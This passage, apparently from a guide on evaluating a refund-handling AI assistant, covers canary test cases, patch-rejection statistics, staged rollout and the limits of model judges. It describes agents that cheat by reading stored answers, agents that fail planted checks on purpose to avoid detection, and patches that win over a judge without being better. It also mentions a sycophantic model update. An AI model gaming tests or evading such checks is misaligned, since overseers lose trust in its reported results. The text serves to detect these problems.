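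One safeguard is to plant a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when a faulty test case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal compliance violation, and agents that had found the stored answers passed it. He now plants such cases deliberately, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The refund shop could include a request whose recorded answer is a refund of $41.17 that nothing in the order or the policy justifies. It should leave this case out of the success rate. An agent that cheats selectively could fail the planted case on purpose, and the case can't reveal an accidental misreading of "30 days".

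In about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a planted case | 1 |

Wahi overstates the record by describing each as a bad promotion that did not happen. The loop did promote the placeholder, for instance. The two patches with too many examples may have been harmless, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the program allowed only one.

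The six reversals are the most informative because the mechanical checks and the judge had both approved each patch, and only running it revealed the decline. One suite's score fell from 88.9% to 33.3%, far more than the one-case difference usually seen between reruns. Smaller declines could have been noise, so the loop may also have discarded some good patches. Wahi can't say how many bad patches got through, the number a manager would most want to know.

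Running the tests is also the most expensive step. In one cycle on the largest suite, diagnosing the problem and writing and grading the patch took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation took about 45 million. It makes sense to run the free mechanical checks first, but cutting back on the final measurement to save money would remove the best safeguard.

### Release and conflicting signals

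Test requests may not resemble what customers send, so the shop should next give the new version to a random 5% of customers. It should assign by customer rather than by request so that anyone who writes back gets the same version. Anthropic notes that such comparisons measure real outcomes but take days or weeks and reveal little about why a number changed, so staff also need to read conversations.

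The manager should set limits that take daily checks into account. Suppose the shop stops the new version if it makes seven errors in a day. With the earlier figures of 50 requests a day and a 4% error rate, this rule would stop a version as reliable as the old one about 5% of the time over two weeks. It would catch a jump to a 20% error rate on the first day about 90% of the time. For a serious fault, such as paying a customer twice, one case should be enough to stop the new version. Restoring the old instructions doesn't recover money or repair a wrong refusal, so the shop needs a list of everyone the new version served.

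The three kinds of signal will sometimes disagree:

| Result | Possible reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More correct decisions, lower ratings | The assistant now refuses more customers who are not owed a refund | Compare ratings separately for customers with the same correct outcome |
| Higher ratings, fewer correct decisions | The assistant grants refunds that the policy forbids | Restore the old version |
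| Fewer errors, no more correct decisions | The assistant attempts less, or new code hides errors | Count handovers and check the payment service's log |
| Better test results, more complaints | The tests lack the cases that customers complain about | Have staff label those cases and add them to the tests |

The ledger is better evidence than a rating of whether the shop paid the right amount, but ratings and follow-up questions are better evidence of whether the customer understood the reply. The manager should keep these measures separate, because a single weighted score would let friendlier messages make up for wrong payments. Requiring every measure to improve would block many good fixes by chance, so one main measure should decide whether the fix has worked, and the others should count against it only if they decline substantially.

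If nobody can explain a conflict, the shop can keep the new version at 5% while staff read the cases behind the conflict. OpenAI let favourable user reactions outweigh its expert testers' unease when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Before expanding the release, a manager in that position should find out what the testers noticed.

### What a model judge can still do

No rule can check whether a refusal is considerate or an explanation is easy to follow. A model judge can compare the old and new replies to the same request, in both orders and with the version labels hidden. The shop should show it only pairs in which both decisions were correct. Otherwise a well-written wrong refusal may beat a plain correct refund. People still need to label some of the new replies, because the fix may have changed the judge's error rates.

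The judge can also help choose which replies people read. If it rates the new replies as colder, staff can read 30 of them and decide whether they agree. A false alarm then takes an hour of their time but doesn't lead them to discard a good fix. An independent judge can also flag a flawed rubric, as one did for Zhang and colleagues.

A judge can also review the wording of a fix. Wahi's judge checks whether a new rule would still be correct if all the test cases were replaced with different ones. "Count from the delivery date" passes because it comes from the shop's policy. "Approve requests about lamps" fails if its only basis is that three test customers had bought lamps. A program can't easily tell these apart, since the same sentence may be a real policy in one shop and a memorised answer in another.

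Wahi allows the optimizer three attempts to satisfy the judge, and each new attempt can use the judge's earlier objections. He acknowledges that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better or just more persuasive to the judge. The judge's approval should therefore only allow a fix to proceed to testing, and a fix that fails a test should be rejected even if the judge approved it.
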